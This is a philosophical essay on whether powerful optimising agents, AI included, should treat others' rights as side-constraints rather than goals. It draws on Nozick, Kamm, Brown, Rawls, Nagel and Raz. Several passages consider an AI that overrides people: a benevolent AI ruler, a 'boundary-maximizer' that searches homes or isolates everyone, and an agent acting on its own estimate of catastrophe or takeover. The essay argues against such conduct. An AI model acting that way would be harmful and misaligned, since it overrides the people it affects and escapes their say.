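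Hamilton also discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argued in 2022 that rule by algorithm could *reduce* domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion and isn't swayed by hunger or pride. But they accepted that a bank's lending algorithm might pass on the will of its creators unless customers could challenge its decisions. The claim that an algorithm has no will fits a fixed loan formula better than an optimiser, because Pettit counts as an agent any system that, like an optimiser, reliably pursues goals guided by its picture of its surroundings.

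Some writers worry that *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems act on chosen values, could impose those values on users. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, see coercion as the main danger. They imagine a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. If this is coercion, whoever chose the assistant's rules is the coercer, and the assistant is only the means. But the user isn't coerced if they can easily buy the meat themselves or use another assistant, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. It would be different if everyone had to shop through that one assistant. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against AI monopolies and against too much similarity in the values of AI systems.

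Under Pettit's definition, people can be dominated without being coerced. Suppose everyone depends on one assistant, which currently buys whatever they ask for, including meat. The assistant coerces nobody, but if nothing stops the company that runs it from changing the rules overnight, its users are like employees who can speak freely only because their employer permits it. Being able to switch to a rival assistant would help them even if they never did.

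In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), an AI safety researcher objects to the idea of a benevolent AI ruler. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems might one day give people resources based on what the systems thought it made sense to reward. The researcher compares this arrangement to a parent looking after children and considers it rather close to a benevolent dictatorship. The researcher thinks no single entity should be in charge, however good its character, and argues that the United States has thrived because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints.

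The American example mainly shows that rulers are unreliable, which leaves open whether a better-designed ruler would need fewer checks. The researcher also insists that a model's personality can never replace the democratic process, and this claim doesn't depend on the model making mistakes. People who lived on an allowance from such an AI could not change the terms, even if they were all rich. They would rely on its view of what deserves a reward and on its continuing to want to reward them, much as Kant's imagined subjects rely on their ruler.

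## Restraint as a limit on action, not a goal

Suppose a powerful agent accepts that Maria's house is hers and that taking it over would wrong her. It might conclude that it should use its power to make such wrongs as rare as possible. It could then take over her house if doing so would prevent more such wrongs elsewhere, even though its goal seems to take her rights seriously.

Imagine that a gang is about to break into five houses across town. What they really want is a rare stamp, and they would go home if they had it. The stamp is in Maria's house, and nobody can reach her to ask for it. Ann can't stop the gang or warn anyone in time, but she could break in, take the stamp and hand it over. Each of the six householders would lose about the same amount. If Ann acts there will be one break-in, and if she doesn't there will be five. (Using force on the gang would raise different questions,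 because the gang, unlike Maria, is doing something wrong.)

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick uses the term "utilitarianism of rights" for the view that Ann should break in. This view works like ordinary utilitarianism, except that the goal is to minimise rights violations rather than maximise happiness. In his example, someone punishes an innocent person to calm a mob that would otherwise go through part of a town killing and burning. Giving rights more weight in the goal strengthens the case for violating Maria's. If each break-in scores −1, Ann compares −1 with −5, and if each scores −1,000, she compares −1,000 with −5,000.

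Nozick's alternative is a *side-constraint*. Ann first rules out every act that would violate someone's rights, then pursues whatever goals she likes with the acts that remain. She may fit locks all over town, but she never weighs Maria's break-in against the other five. A side-constraint therefore differs from a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

### If violations are bad, why not minimise them?

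Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, asks how such a constraint can be rational. Anyone who forbids Ann to break in presumably thinks break-ins are bad, and her breaking in would mean fewer of them. "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?" Philosophers call this the *paradox of deontology*. (Deontology is the kind of ethics that forbids some acts even when they would have better results.)

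The puzzle relies on what Scheffler calls maximising rationality: if one option is certain to achieve a desirable goal better than another, it is rational, other things being equal, to choose the better option. People who aren't utilitarians reason this way every day, so a defender of constraints can't dismiss the puzzle as a utilitarian trick.

The philosopher Philippa Foot tried to dissolve the puzzle by denying that Ann's break-in would produce a "better state of affairs". She thought such comparisons are a matter of benevolence, which applies only to choices among acts that justice permits. Scheffler replies that we understand what people mean when they worry that respecting a right will have worse results. The puzzle can also be stated without the phrase, by counting break-ins.

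Ann could say instead that her goal was never to reduce break-ins, only to commit none herself. But if it doesn't matter morally whether break-ins happen, Scheffler finds it hard to see why she shouldn't commit one whenever it suits her. If it does matter, she is passing up a chance to reduce their number. He concludes that her defender must either find a reason against committing a break-in other than that break-ins are bad, or show that there is more to rationality than maximising. He does neither himself, but thinks both remain possible.

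### Looking for the further reason

Nozick answers that people are separate. I may put up with the dentist's drill now to avoid toothache later, because I am the one who benefits. A society isn't a person, so it can't make that sort of trade. Sacrificing one person for others, he writes, only "uses him and benefits the others".

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the other householders' gains make up for Maria's loss, because nothing compensates *her*. But the other householders are separate people too, and nothing will compensate them if the gang comes. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* also seems to claim too much for the separateness of persons. According to *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Nozick's discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Perhaps separateness means only that we should give extra weight to a loss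 imposed on one person. Nozick admits that the argument doesn't yet forbid using force on people for their own benefit, such as making Maria listen to Mozart. To rule that out, he relies on the further thought that each person has a life of their own to lead.

Thomas Nagel treats constraints as *agent-relative* reasons, which can't be stated without referring to the person who has them. Everyone can share the aim of reducing break-ins. But if each person has a reason not to break in *themselves*, Ann's aim differs from Ben's because each concerns that person's own actions. This describes constraints accurately but doesn't justify them, and it can make Ann sound more concerned with avoiding wrongdoing herself than with Maria. In *Personal Rights and Public Space*, Nagel (1995) instead bases constraints on the status of the potential victim. Rights make each member of the moral community *inviolable*,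 a status that doesn't depend on costs and benefits or add up across people.

Frances Kamm has developed this idea. Burri (2016), in *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference*, explains it with a case in which a killer has tied five people to a track and sent a runaway trolley towards them. You could stop the trolley by pushing a massive man off a bridge into its path, which would kill him. Most people think you mustn't. On Kamm's account, how inviolable people are depends on what morality permits others to do to them, not on how often others hurt them. If the five die, the killer has wronged them, but he hasn't made them less inviolable. If morality permitted you to push the man, everyone would be less inviolable, including the five, because it would also permit others to use any of them in the same way.

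So Ann can't make people more inviolable by breaking into Maria's house, because what she does tonight doesn't change what is permissible. The constraint therefore no longer seems to defeat its own purpose. But this doesn't show that people have such a high status, and someone tied to a track might gladly give up some of that status to be rescued. Burri answers that people can set their own goals and live by their own ideas of the good, and so should be in charge of their own bodies and minds. She quotes the philosopher Warren Quinn, who thought that a morality allowing others to injure us whenever that was collectively best would treat each of us as "a cell in the collective whole".

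Michael Otsuka objects that being in charge of one's life includes being able to defend it. People might then be more sovereign overall if rescuers could sometimes use bystanders. Burri replies that a country under attack may fight the attacker but may not seize a neutral neighbour's resources, because a country whose resources others may seize isn't fully sovereign. Likewise, a rule that let Ann use Maria's house would give householders more protection but less authority over their own homes.

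This suggests an answer to Scheffler. It is wrong for Ann to enter Maria's house because Maria gets to decide who enters. The gang's plans give five other people a complaint against the gang, but Ann still doesn't have Maria's permission. Someone who thinks only the damage matters won't accept this, but they would also have to say that the stranger's harmless nap in Ripstein's example wasn't wrong.

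### Writing a constraint into a ranking

Some philosophers think they can turn any such constraint back into a goal. They *consequentialise* a moral theory by finding a ranking of outcomes on which the acts it permits are exactly those with the best outcomes. To do this, they include whatever matters about an act according to the theory in the description of its outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who shouldn't break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Other things being equal, two broken promises are worse than one, so if everyone shared the same ranking of outcomes, Abe should break his. The consequentialiser therefore gives Abe his own ranking, in which breaking his promise is worse than Bert and Carl breaking theirs.

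Even this isn't always enough. Suppose Ann owes the gang money and knows that if she doesn't steal Maria's stamp tonight, she will give in to pressure next week and break into five houses herself. If the constraint is strict, she still mustn't steal the stamp.

| What Ann does tonight | Break-ins by anyone | Break-ins by Ann, ever | Break-ins by Ann tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs Maria to stop the gang | 1 | 1 | 1 |
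| Lets the gang go ahead | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Robs Maria to pay her debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waits, and gives in next week | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If Ann's goal is to minimise break-ins by anyone, she robs Maria in both cases. If her goal is to minimise her own break-ins over her lifetime, she robs Maria only in the second. To leave Maria alone in both, she needs a ranking that singles out what she does tonight, and she will need a new one next week. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* accordingly describes the method as allowing value to be relative to both the agent and the time. In its example, an absolute ban on lying becomes roughly an instruction to each agent to treat her own lies as infinitely bad. Nozick had foreseen this use of "my" and infinite weights, which he called "gimmicky".

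Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved which theories fit a single ranking. He supposes that a theory tells each agent which worlds she may choose from any finite list. It counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds on which the permitted choices are always the best ones available. A theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: from the same list, all agents may choose the same worlds.
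- No moral dilemmas: every list contains at least one permitted choice.
- Dominance: if x is permitted and y is forbidden on one list, then y is forbidden on every list that includes x.

Side-constraints are not agent-neutral. If the only options are a world where Ann breaks in and Ben doesn't, and a world where Ben does and Ann doesn't, Ann must choose the second and Ben must choose the first. They cannot both be following a shared ranking of the two worlds. A theory with several absolute bans allows dilemmas if someone can face a choice in which every option violates one of them.

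Theories that accept "good enough" can fail dominance. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the best available total of well-being. If three available acts produce totals of 100, 80 and 120, the act that produces 100 is permitted and the act that produces 80 is forbidden. If the third act produced 60 instead of 120, the act that produces 80 would be permitted, although the act that produces 100 would still be available.

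To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Brown builds the ranking from pairs. One world is at least as good as another if an agent may choose it when those are the only two options. Because there are no dilemmas, at least one option in each pair is permitted, so every pair can be compared. The ranking must also be transitive. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but z is better than x. By dominance, x is forbidden whenever z is available, including when all three are. If y were permitted among the three, dominance would also forbid x whenever y is available, but x is permitted against y. So y is forbidden too. By the same reasoning z is forbidden, which leaves no permitted option and so creates a dilemma. Dominance then extends the ranking to larger sets of options, and agent neutrality makes it the same for every agent.

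Brown accepts that agent-relative rankings can reproduce some of the theories that fail. But then each person has something different to maximise, so there is no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise.

One can therefore often describe a liberal as an optimiser, provided that the ranking of outcomes can change with the person and the moment. This description explains little, because similar translations work in other directions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can "Kantianise" utilitarianism by supposing that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure, which would make an optimiser a kind of Kantian.

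Describing restraint as a goal also obscures a practical difference. An ordinary optimiser can hand its goal to a stronger servant and expect better results. But if Ann's servant adopts the goal that *Ann* commit no break-ins tonight, it may lock her in her bedroom or rob Maria itself. Ann has to limit the servant's own actions.

### Promoting boundaries and honouring them

The difference between a goal and a limit matters more as an agent gets stronger. In a comment on *Being nicer than Clippy*, tailcalled worries about an AI that acts as a "boundary-maximizer". Suppose such an agent counts searching a home as 1 unit of violation and a burglary as 500. Searching 1,000 homes for burglars' tools adds 1,000 units, but if it stops three burglaries it prevents 1,500, so the agent searches every home. It could reduce violations further by moving each person to a separate island, which would violate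 everyone's boundaries once but prevent all later violations. Nozick notes that we don't value our rights this way, since we would rather live in a desirable society where people sometimes violate them than survive alone on a desert island.

Such an agent would also reward people for describing their wishes as boundary violations, as tailcalled feared. If Ben says the sight of the paperclips next door invades his personal space, the agent may clear his neighbour's garage. Tailcalled thinks encouraging people to obsess over every little violation would be bad for their mental health. Someone could also claim most of the agent's attention by making huge numbers of copies of the simplest creature whose boundaries count.

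An agent that *honours* boundaries instead keeps its own actions within them. It stays out of Ben's house, whatever he thinks of paperclips, and out of his neighbour's garage. Ben may still exaggerate the size of his sphere, but this can only keep the agent further away from him, not recruit it against his neighbour.

Respecting boundaries has its own weaknesses. A crowd of copied creatures could still stand in the agent's way. Tailcalled also objects that boundaries only block things, so an agent with unchanged aims will look for the nearest plan they allow. For example, an optimiser that may not enter Maria's house could buy the rest of the street and close the shops until she moves. More prohibitions might help, but they would work better in an agent that also gave her wishes some weight of their own, as Carlsmith recommends.

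Respecting other people's boundaries doesn't by itself stop burglars. But an agent can also reduce violations by others, as long as it commits none itself. For example, it can sell locks or walk people home at night.

### When enough is at stake

Most people would tell Ann to break a window in Maria's house and use the phone inside if that were the only way to save the town from a fire. Rawling, in *Deontology*, defines a *threshold constraint* as one that forbids certain kinds of act only up to a threshold. Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether constraints may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Burri allows stepping on someone's toes to save five people from a murderer, and thinks most of us would accept graver violations if they prevented enough others.

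*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) reports the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are arbitrary additions that rescue a theory from its counterexamples. Suppose Ann may kill one person to save 1,000 but not to save 999. One more person in danger then makes the killing permissible, although that person's life is worth no more than anyone else's. Cook defends thresholds in a thesis but treats arbitrariness as one of the main worries about them. Part of the worry is about the sharp line, and a threshold could be vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain.

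It is harder to answer the suspicion that anyone who accepts a threshold already thinks like an optimiser and disagrees only about how large a gain justifies abandoning restraint. In Nozick's example, a tool borrowed on condition that you don't use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds some amount is still a tool.

If everything an agent values counts towards the threshold, the value an optimiser places on filling a galaxy with paperclips can exceed that threshold as easily as it could outweigh a penalty for using force.

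But the examples that make thresholds attractive involve serious losses. Without the phone call, people will lose their homes or their lives, whereas if the optimiser leaves Maria alone, the galaxy merely contains less of what the optimiser likes. A threshold can also require that the losses an action prevents be comparable to the one it imposes. Burri suggests that sometimes no number of smaller harms can outweigh a single much more serious one. If so, the disappointment of passers-by who would have enjoyed a rose garden can't justify taking Maria's home, however many of them there are.

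The violation also has to be necessary. Ann may break the window only because there is no other phone. An agent that can rebuild a galaxy has more at stake, but it can usually spare one house or offer Maria a price she would accept, so it can rarely claim that violating her rights is necessary. Its ability to find alternatives is less reassuring if its plan requires the whole Earth.

These limits also don't stop an agent that sincerely sees a catastrophe where others don't. Some total utilitarians would say that failing to create trillions of happy people is a terrible loss, while Maria may deny that people who never exist lose anything. Small probabilities make the problem worse, because a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives is worth a thousand lives on average, and an agent that counts such chances in full will find an emergency almost anywhere. The threshold could require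 that the danger be likely and that people who don't share the agent's ranking can also recognise it. The agent's own estimate of the stakes, however large, would then not be enough to meet the threshold.

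## Justifying power to those who disagree

If only dangers that other people can recognise count towards a threshold, those people get some say in what a powerful agent may do. The agent may object that being mistaken doesn't usually give people a veto. If it has correctly worked out that Maria's life would go better with Mozart, for example, then she is mistaken about her stamps. Many liberal philosophers reply that being right isn't enough, because anyone who uses force on people owes them a justification they could accept.

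### The argument from respect

The philosopher Charles Larmore bases this duty on people's ability to think and act for reasons. In a passage that Butcher (2023) quotes in *Justice and the Good*, Larmore argues that someone who gets others to obey a rule only by threatening them ignores this ability and treats them merely as means. The argument has roughly three steps:

1. Respect for people who can reason requires anyone who uses force on them to have a justification that they could accept.
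2. If the force rests only on contested values, some of them could not accept the justification.
3. So using force on that basis is wrong, even if the values are correct.

If "could accept" meant "would accept", burglars could veto the law against burglary. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks instead whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule, assuming they want to live under rules that others with the same aim couldn't reasonably reject. A burglar who wants the law to protect his own television can't reasonably object to it protecting everyone else's.

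The justification must also be one that people can be expected to accept, not just understand. John Rawls, the political philosopher most closely associated with this approach, used the example of Michael Servetus, who was burned at the stake for heresy in Calvin's Geneva. Rawls remarked that Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but Calvin could hardly expect him to accept the reason.

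Step 2 assumes that people can reject a correct value without being stupid or selfish. Rawls attributed this to the "burdens of judgement", which Althorpe (2019) lists in *The Burden of Total Experience and Epistemic Abstinence*. Evidence is complicated and conflicting, important concepts are vague, and people weigh the same considerations differently. There are often good considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value. A person's whole experience of life also affects how they judge. In Althorpe's example, two people agree on all the facts about poverty and climate change but disagree about which should come first, because one grew up in public housing and the other spent weekends camping. Rawls expected such disagreements to last in any free society, and called the result "reasonable pluralism".

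The argument restricts only the use of force. As Nagel (1987) points out in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, someone who prays for my soul does me no wrong, even if I would have preferred something else. The problem arises when he forces me to attend church or pay for its upkeep. Likewise, the optimiser does Maria no wrong by sending her concert tickets.

Butcher thinks the duty to justify power extends beyond the people subject to it. Citizens of a democracy share responsibility for its laws, so a law that wrongs some of them can make the rest unwilling accomplices. This seems relevant to an agent that claims to act for humanity. If it takes Maria's house on everyone's behalf, it has to justify that to Ben as well as to Maria.

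Step 1 is itself a contested moral claim, so someone could complain that liberals impose it on people who reject it. Nagel accepts that not everyone will agree with it, but he regards it as a limit on how people may pursue their other values rather than one more value competing with them. The complaint is also weaker against an agent that only holds back, since the optimiser doesn't impose liberalism on Maria by staying out of her house.

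### Sure of a belief but barred from enforcing it

A religious believer who thinks that people outside the true church will suffer for ever has more reason than most to resist the argument, since respecting their freedom seems a poor substitute for saving them. Nagel tried to show that such a believer could remain certain of that doctrine and still have no right to use force.

Nagel imagines a Catholic deciding whether to support restrictions on Protestant worship. The Catholic thinks the restrictions would save Protestants from damnation, but they would also prevent Protestants from practising their religion and, more generally, from doing what they want. Nagel argues that the Catholic should judge the policy as interference with religious practice, because both sides can agree on that description and neither wants to suffer such interference. Judging the policy by how far people get what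 they want would favour the preference utilitarian's controversial idea of the good.

The Catholic could reply that interfering with a religion is bad only if the religion is true. Nagel's answer is *epistemological restraint*. I can't believe something without thinking it true, but from the outside, my believing it is very different from its being true. Unless I can support the belief by standards others can also use, an appeal to its truth is really an appeal to my belief in it. None of us would let other people restrict our freedom merely because of what they believe.

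Nagel proposes two tests for using a belief to justify force. First, I must be able to give others my grounds, so that they can judge on the same basis. Second, if they still disagree, I must expect their error to have some explanation besides their failure to see the truth, such as a gap in their evidence or a slip in their reasoning. Beliefs that rest on faith or revelation fail these tests, but most factual beliefs and many moral ones pass, even if the disagreement never ends, so a majority may set taxes that a minority thinks too high.

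The optimiser might be able to justify to Maria its prediction that she will enjoy Mozart, since it can show her the evidence, but it probably couldn't justify to her its conviction that Mozart's pleasures are finer than those of stamp collecting. A paperclipper that simply wants her steel has no belief to justify to her.

Nagel thought that disagreements about abortion, sexual conduct and killing animals for food should also call for restraint, because they seem to come down to a clash of personal convictions. This would count against the prisoner's takeover even in the original story, which includes factory farming. Many people will think it counts against Nagel's tests instead, since the farmed animals have much more at stake than either side's convictions.

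The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected in 1990 that the distinction between belief and truth can't support Nagel's argument, because to believe something is to hold it true. The Catholic's reason for acting is that souls are in danger, not that he believes they are. If his grounds are good enough for him to believe it, it is hard to see why they aren't good enough for others. If they aren't good enough for him, he should become less certain, and Nagel's argument then depends on the religious doubt it was supposed to avoid.

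Althorpe replies that a person can have good grounds that he can't pass on. A Jewish woman whose family suffered persecution may distrust any government that claims to know what is best for people, and no summary of her family's history would give a stranger all her grounds for that distrust. This explains why others can reasonably disagree with her while she remains confident, but not why she should refrain from acting. An eyewitness to a robbery can't pass on her experience to the jury either, yet courts still rely on her testimony. A moral reason for holding back still seems to be missing, which brings the argument back to step 1.

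Nagel later gave up the argument from epistemological restraint. According to a review in the London Review of Books, his 1991 book *Equality and Partiality* instead holds that a political system is legitimate only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Such a system has to respect both the equal importance of everyone's life and the fact that each person has their own life to live. Under this standard, the Catholic can remain certain of his faith but may not ask Protestants to live by it.

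### Promoting good lives

*Perfectionists* reject step 1, or at least the version that keeps ideas of the good out of politics. They think a state may promote a way of life because it is good. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that people need autonomy to live well, but that it is valuable only when they use it to pursue something worthwhile. So a government should make sure people have plenty of good options, but it has no duty to preserve bad ones. For example, it may subsidise theatres and tax gambling.

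Raz still strongly opposed forcing people to live well. Coercion treats them as subject to someone else's will, which is an insult. Criminal punishment is also very indiscriminate. Someone imprisoned for gambling loses the chance to gamble, but also most of his chances to do anything better. Raz therefore ended up close to Mill's harm principle.

Raz's position is attractive because it lets the optimiser maintain that it is right about Mozart and still gives it a reason not to take the stamps. But a sufficiently precise optimiser could take the stamps and leave every other option open. The complaint about bluntness would then no longer apply, though the complaint about insult would. The rest of Raz's case depends on how much autonomy matters, and an agent that cares only about the quality of people's pleasures could deny that autonomy matters at all.

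Butcher, who is sympathetic to Raz, doubts that politics could do without ideas of the good. To decide which freedoms deserve constitutional protection, people have to ask what freedom is good for. Banning parking in the high street probably stops more people from doing what they want than banning a small religion would, but nobody thinks the parking ban is the greater threat to liberty.

### Disagreement about justice

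People also disagree about justice. Thoughtful citizens hold different views about abortion and about how much tax the rich should pay, and every state enforces some view on both. The *asymmetry objection* is that if reasonable disagreement makes it wrong to enforce a view of the good life, it is unclear why enforcing a view of justice isn't also wrong.

Gerald Gaus accepts the parallel and allows state action only on principles that every reasonable person has conclusive reason to prefer to the alternatives. Jonathan Quong, a defender of Rawls, replies that reasonable people would agree only on principles as vague as "everyone should have their fair share", which give a government almost no guidance (reported in Fowler and Stemplowska, 2014, *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*).

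Quong's own solution is to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. In a *foundational* disagreement, people share no premises that could settle it. Mike opposes recreational drugs because God forbids them, while Sara thinks an act can't be wrong unless it affects other people. In a *justificatory* disagreement, people share the relevant values but draw different conclusions. Tony and Sara both care about religious freedom and equal opportunity, but Sara thinks the government should make the Catholic Church ordain women, and Tony disagrees. If Sara loses a fair vote, the winning policy still rests on a value she holds. Quong claims that reasonable disagreements about justice are always justificatory and those about the good life are nearly always foundational. He adds that a vote can't make it legitimate to enforce an idea of the good life, because the policy would still rest on reasons that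 some people reasonably reject.

Fowler and Stemplowska reply that this depends on how much the two sides have to share. Suppose Alice thinks workers have a right to privacy, while Rob thinks privacy at work has no value. If they must share *every* relevant value, their dispute is foundational even though it is about justice. If they only need to share a belief in freedom and equality, Rob may have to obey a law based on a value he rejects. But then people who share those basic commitments could presumably vote on the good life as well. Quong can require each side to give the relevant values a plausible weight, but Sara might find Tony's weighting harder to accept than someone else's religious premise.

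This reply seems to succeed against Quong's way of drawing the line. It may be better to ask whether people need a common rule. Ann and Ben need the same rule about sunlight, but Maria can collect stamps while Alicia listens to noise music. Nagel similarly notes that a state can't leave the death penalty to each citizen's conscience. The test is less useful for abortion, because people disagree about whether it is a private choice, and a state that leaves the choice to individuals has in effect taken a side.

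Even if the asymmetry objection succeeds, it doesn't help an agent that wants to impose its views unilaterally. One can respond by restraining the enforcement of justice as well, or by letting people vote on both justice and the good. Either way, the optimiser needs a fair procedure that includes Maria.

### Permitting what one thinks wrong

Leaving people alone is harder when one thinks they are doing something wrong, not just wasting time. In an essay in Heyd's collection *Toleration* (1996), the philosopher Bernard Williams says that toleration is "required only for the intolerable". A tolerant person seems to think both that something shouldn't happen and that it is good to let it happen.

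Much of what people call toleration avoids this puzzle. After Europe's religious wars, some people came to doubt that anyone could know which church was right, and others decided that God didn't much mind which one people chose. They no longer disapproved strongly enough for their attitude to count as toleration. Toleration also depends on the reason for holding back. Affolter (2010), in *Tolerance as a Moral and Political Virtue*, imagines Alice, who would like the government to act against private schools but keeps quiet because she earns her living catering for their fundraisers. She is acting out of self-interest, but she would be tolerant if she kept quiet because she thought parents had a right to choose.

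Affolter also describes Walter, who objects to interracial marriage but on principle never criticises the couples in public. If his friends persuade him that there is nothing wrong with such marriages, he becomes more tolerant, although he now has less to tolerate. So tolerance also requires some sense of what deserves disapproval. An optimiser that disapproved of every hobby except the best one would lack this sense, even if it restrained itself.

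Williams answers the puzzle by arguing that a tolerant person can think her neighbour's way of life is bad and also think it good that he runs his own life. These two values conflict, but holding both is not a contradiction. However, this gives no reason for toleration to people who don't value autonomy, and they are often the ones who most need persuading. A liberal can tell devout parents that the state never forced their children out of the faith, but the parents may care much more that their children have left. Williams therefore doubted that toleration could rest on autonomy alone. He hoped that scepticism, horror at the cruelty of persecution and, if necessary, a balance of power would also support it.

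Scanlon, in another essay in the collection, bases toleration on the relationship between fellow citizens. He admits that it has drawbacks. He is happy for other people to swim naked, for example, but he wouldn't want to live in a society where wearing trunks drew stares. Tolerant people accept that others have as much right as they do to influence what their society becomes. In return, they can disagree with their neighbours without treating them as rivals for the same territory. Scanlon thinks this is especially clear to parents. Their children may grow up to want a different society, and an intolerant parent has to make even his own children's standing depend on their agreeing with him.

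The philosopher Rainer Forst divides toleration into three parts. A tolerant person has a reason to *object* to a practice, a stronger reason to *accept* it anyway, and a limit beyond which people should *reject* a practice. Forst thinks the most important question is who sets the limit. Henry IV of France permitted Protestants to worship in certain places under the Edict of Nantes in 1598, and Louis XIV withdrew the permission in 1685. Forst contrasts this with toleration based on respect, in which nobody may claim a right that they deny to others or rely on reasons that others needn't share. If the optimiser lets Maria keep her stamps out of generosity, her position is like that of the French Protestants, because it could withdraw its permission.

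### A fixed floor of values

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that some people take respect for disagreement too far, at least in AI. They criticise proposals to train AI systems to represent the range of values that humans hold. Roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and a system that faithfully represented them would endorse it. Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to solve people's problems competently while meeting fixed minimum standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Systems should adapt to local values only within those standards. They could take account of a culture in which people rely on their families in old age, but they shouldn't help anyone pay a bribe, even where bribery is normal.

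Part of this proposal would protect people from an optimiser. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a constraint, so a system may not deceive people even when doing so would benefit them. For example, it couldn't trick Maria into giving up her stamps.

They reply to the objection that the floor is a product of Western culture by arguing that each part of it depends on something other than popularity. Accuracy, for instance, depends on the facts, and lawfulness on whether a society applies its rules predictably. But this leaves the floor weaker than they seem to want. They criticise the dozens of countries that criminalise gay sex, yet a state could enforce such a ban predictably and explain it honestly. To object to the ban itself, they need a further value, such as freedom in private life, which is as contested as the values they wanted to exclude.

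The proposal also conflicts with the argument from respect less than it seems to, because an assistant can refuse to arrange a bribe without coercing anyone, just as one can refuse to buy meat. Enforcing the floor on people who reject it would need a separate justification.

### Which agents have a claim

Rawls thought that a justification had to satisfy only *reasonable* people, who offer fair terms of cooperation, keep to them if others do, and accept the burdens of judgement. So Calvin can't object that a ban on burning heretics rests on values he doesn't share. But unreasonable people still have some claims. Scanlon thinks that those who preach intolerance have a right to speak because they are fellow citizens, even though their opinions deserve no special respect.

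People can be reasonable in this sense and still reason badly about some things. Althorpe discusses Erin Kelly and Lionel McPherson, who think that justice may require us to respect the claims of people whose views seem plainly irrational. Someone who believes that paperclips please the gods but keeps to fair terms with his neighbours would qualify. Including such people seems wise, because a very intelligent agent could find mistakes in almost anyone's reasoning. If mistakes disqualified people, the agent would have to justify itself only to its equals.

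Aliens don't fit easily into an argument about fellow citizens, and Rawls had a separate account of how to treat foreign peoples. But Larmore's argument depends only on the ability to act for reasons, which the slow aliens have. By taking over, the prisoner would also become their ruler and make the rules for a society in which they all had to live, so even Scanlon's kind of reason would begin to apply to him.

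The case of an agent that reasons well but has no conscious experience is less clear. Carlsmith takes consciousness seriously but is unusually open to tolerating such agents. He doubts that our present idea of consciousness is clear enough to matter so much morally. He also imagines aliens who inspect human brains and conclude that we aren't "schmonscious", because we lack some feature they consider essential. We wouldn't want them to treat this as permission to ignore us. And if respect for boundaries developed partly to help agents with different aims cooperate, what the agents feel may not matter for that purpose. Carlsmith admits that someone who drops consciousness as the test needs another way to explain why people may own laptops but not slaves. He tentatively suggests considering how sophisticated an agent is and whether, in other circumstances, it would have been a good partner for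 cooperation.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, take a more definite test from Rawls, who counted someone as a full and equal member of society if they had two "moral powers". The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. The second is a capacity for a conception of the good, roughly the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of what is worth doing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires feelings, so a machine could in principle have both and be a person without being conscious.

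They don't think current AI systems have these powers, or that later ones will acquire them unless developers deliberately build them in. The powers also take time to exercise. A system that ran for only a few minutes might conceivably feel something, but it would be much harder to regard as a person.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that adding consciousness to Rawls's conditions would base citizenship on the sort of disputed philosophical theory that Rawls wanted to keep out of politics. They tentatively prefer to accept that artificial persons are possible and to rethink what different kinds of person would owe each other. Identical rights would cause trouble because if a system could copy itself a million times before an election, giving each copy a vote would put everyone else under its control.

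Their view fits Larmore's version of the argument from respect, which is based on people's ability to reason and not on their feelings. Someone who can't believe that we could wrong an unfeeling machine probably thinks that coercion is wrong partly because of how it feels to be coerced. That is reasonable, but it makes respect depend on feelings as well as the ability to reason.

A pure paperclipper would fail Rawls's test even if it were conscious. It has an aim, but it has no sense of justice if it keeps to fair terms only while they lead to more paperclips. On this view, nobody owes it the kind of justification that citizens owe each other. That doesn't make it permissible to do anything to it. A pig has neither of Rawls's moral powers, and people can still wrong it by making it suffer. If the paperclipper can't suffer, people can't wrong it in that way, though Carlsmith would still give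 its wishes some weight.

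## Whether objective values would change the answer

The arguments for restraint so far have mostly left aside whether anyone's values are correct. *Moral realists* think that some values are correct whatever anyone feels about them, much as Jupiter has the moons it has whatever astronomers think. *Anti-realists* deny this. It does not follow from anti-realism alone that nobody may impose their values on others, or from realism alone that people who know the correct values may impose them on everyone else.

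### If no values are correct

In *Interlude* (1972), Williams attacked a view he called vulgar relativism, which holds that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", that what is right for a society is roughly whatever helps it to function, and that it is therefore wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. The last claim uses "wrong" in a sense that isn't relative to any society, which the first claim rules out. For example, someone might say that human sacrifice was right for the Ashanti of West Africa, so outsiders should have left it alone. Under the theory, this "should" can only mean that leaving it alone was useful to the outsiders' own society, which is a different and doubtful claim.

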